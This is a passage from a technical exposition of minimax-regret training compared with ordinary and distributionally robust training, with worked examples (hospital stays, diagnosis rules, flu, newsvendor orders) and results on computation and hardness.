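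The hospital's length-of-stay forecast, where one patient in ten stays 12 days and the others stay 2, shows the difference on a Pearson ball. For squared error, the regret of a forecast is its squared distance from the true mean. Over the ball of radius 0.5, the mean can lie anywhere from 2 to 5.1 days, so the midpoint, 3.6, minimises the highest regret. This forecast is much nearer to the ordinary forecast of 3 days than to the robust forecast of 5.1. Its highest regret is 2.4, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary forecast and 9.7 for the robust one.

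Their main bound applies to a model that minimises worst-case regret on $n$ training examples. With high probability, its regret on every distribution in the set is at most the lowest worst-case regret of any model, plus a term of order $B/\sqrt n$, where $B$ is the largest weight that any distribution gives to an example. The comparable bound for robust training contains the worst-case loss in place of the regret, so it stays large for every distribution if one of them is noisy. For squared error and a convex model class, the extra term for regret shrinks faster, at order $B/n$, while the worst-case loss of robust training can still be off by order $1/\sqrt n$.

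### When regret agrees with ordinary training

Suppose one model is the best in its class on every distribution in the set, as a well-specified model is under covariate shift. Its regret is zero on all of them, so minimax regret selects it, and so does ordinary training given enough data. The two methods agree even when the shifted inputs are much noisier than the training inputs.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a related statement for reinforcement learning, where a policy has to act in many possible environments. A policy is close to the best possible on every mix of environments if and only if it approximately minimises worst-case regret.

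With joint shifts, the 0-1 loss and a full f-divergence ball, whether minimax regret agrees with empirical risk minimization depends on how many rules there are. If there are only two, minimax regret picks the one with the lower ordinary error. Suppose the two rules disagree on a share $s$ of the data, and the first rule is wrong on a part of that region containing a share $a$ of all the data. The first rule's worst regret is concave in $a$, by the same mixing argument that showed $W$ to be concave. It can't exceed $W(s)$, the most weight the adversary can put on the region, and it equals $W(s)$ at $a = s$. A concave function that reaches its maximum at its right end never decreases, so the rule with fewer mistakes has no more worst regret than the other.

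Minimax regret can select a different rule from ordinary and robust training, even over the full ball and with only three deterministic rules. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, rule X misdiagnoses 100, rule Z misdiagnoses a different 100, and rule Y misdiagnoses 51 of X's patients and 51 of Z's. X and Z each have an ordinary error of 10%, against 10.2% for Y, and a worst-case error over the Pearson ball of radius 0.5 of 31.2%, against 31.6% for Y. Ordinary and robust training therefore both select X or Z. But the adversary can choose a shift that makes X's error 30 points higher than Z's, whereas Y's error is never more than 20 points above that of either rule, so minimax regret selects Y. Whether Y is the better choice depends on whether the user believes in shifts concentrated on exactly the patients X misdiagnoses, which is the old objection to the full ball.

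When the share of feverish patients with flu can fall to 20% in some winters, minimising the highest regret and robust training both lead to "flu for nobody", whose highest regret is 12 points, against 18 for the fever rule. A randomised rule that predicts flu for 40% of feverish patients, chosen at random, lowers the highest regret to 7 points.

### Computing regret

Agarwal and Zhang treat training as a game over a finite list of distributions. They first train one model per distribution to find the lowest loss on each. In each round, they then train a model on a weighted average of the distributions and raise the weights of the distributions where that model's regret is high. The output is a random draw of the models from all rounds, so this method also produces a randomised classifier.

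The game needs about $n^2$ rounds for the optimisation error to match the statistical error, or about a million training runs with 1,000 examples. The amount of computation also grows in proportion to the number of distributions. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) replaces full training runs with stochastic updates.

An f-divergence ball contains infinitely many distributions, but for a given pair of models, the worst-case difference in loss over the ball has a dual form like that of the worst-case loss. Finding the worst-case regret also requires a search over all possible rival models, which is generally not a concave problem. According to *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, regret problems are intractable outside a few simple cases, even when the original problem is an easy linear one.

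Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, prove that for Wasserstein balls and a loss that is a maximum of linear functions, evaluating the worst-case regret of even one decision is NP-hard, while the worst-case loss is easy to compute. They offer a convex approximation instead.

They also find that the regret solution is often equal or close to the ordinary one. For smooth losses with a unique ordinary solution, the regret solution moves away from it more slowly than the radius grows, whereas the robust solution typically moves in proportion to the radius. For strictly convex quadratic losses and Wasserstein distances of order 2 or higher, the regret and ordinary solutions coincide at every radius. In the hospital example, this happens because a Wasserstein ball lets the mean move equally far in both directions, so the midpoint is the ordinary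 forecast. The Pearson ball allowed a larger move upwards than downwards.

This doesn't extend to regression with inputs. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) considers linear models that predict several numbers from several inputs, where an adversary moves the data by a distance $\varepsilon$. Ordinary training can then have unlimited regret, because a small move can remove nearly all the variation in one input and leave its coefficient undetermined. Minimizing worst-case regret achieves the best possible rate, and the paper gives an exact convex formulation of this problem. Ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the coefficient matrix also achieves the best rate and takes less computation. Robust training achieves it when there are only a few outputs, but with many inputs and outputs its regret can be larger by a factor that grows like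 the square root of the smaller of the two numbers.

Researchers still disagree about regret as a criterion. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* argues that regret gives the best case as much weight as the worst, so its decisions can be too optimistic for a user who fears losses. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that whether to be more or less cautious than ordinary training should depend on the stakes. In their example, a newsagent buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. Ordinary training leads to an order of 116.6 papers and robust training to 111.5. The larger order earns more under most of the normal demand distributions in the ball, and its advantage there is greater than its shortfall under the others. If the price barely covered the cost, regret would favour the smaller order.
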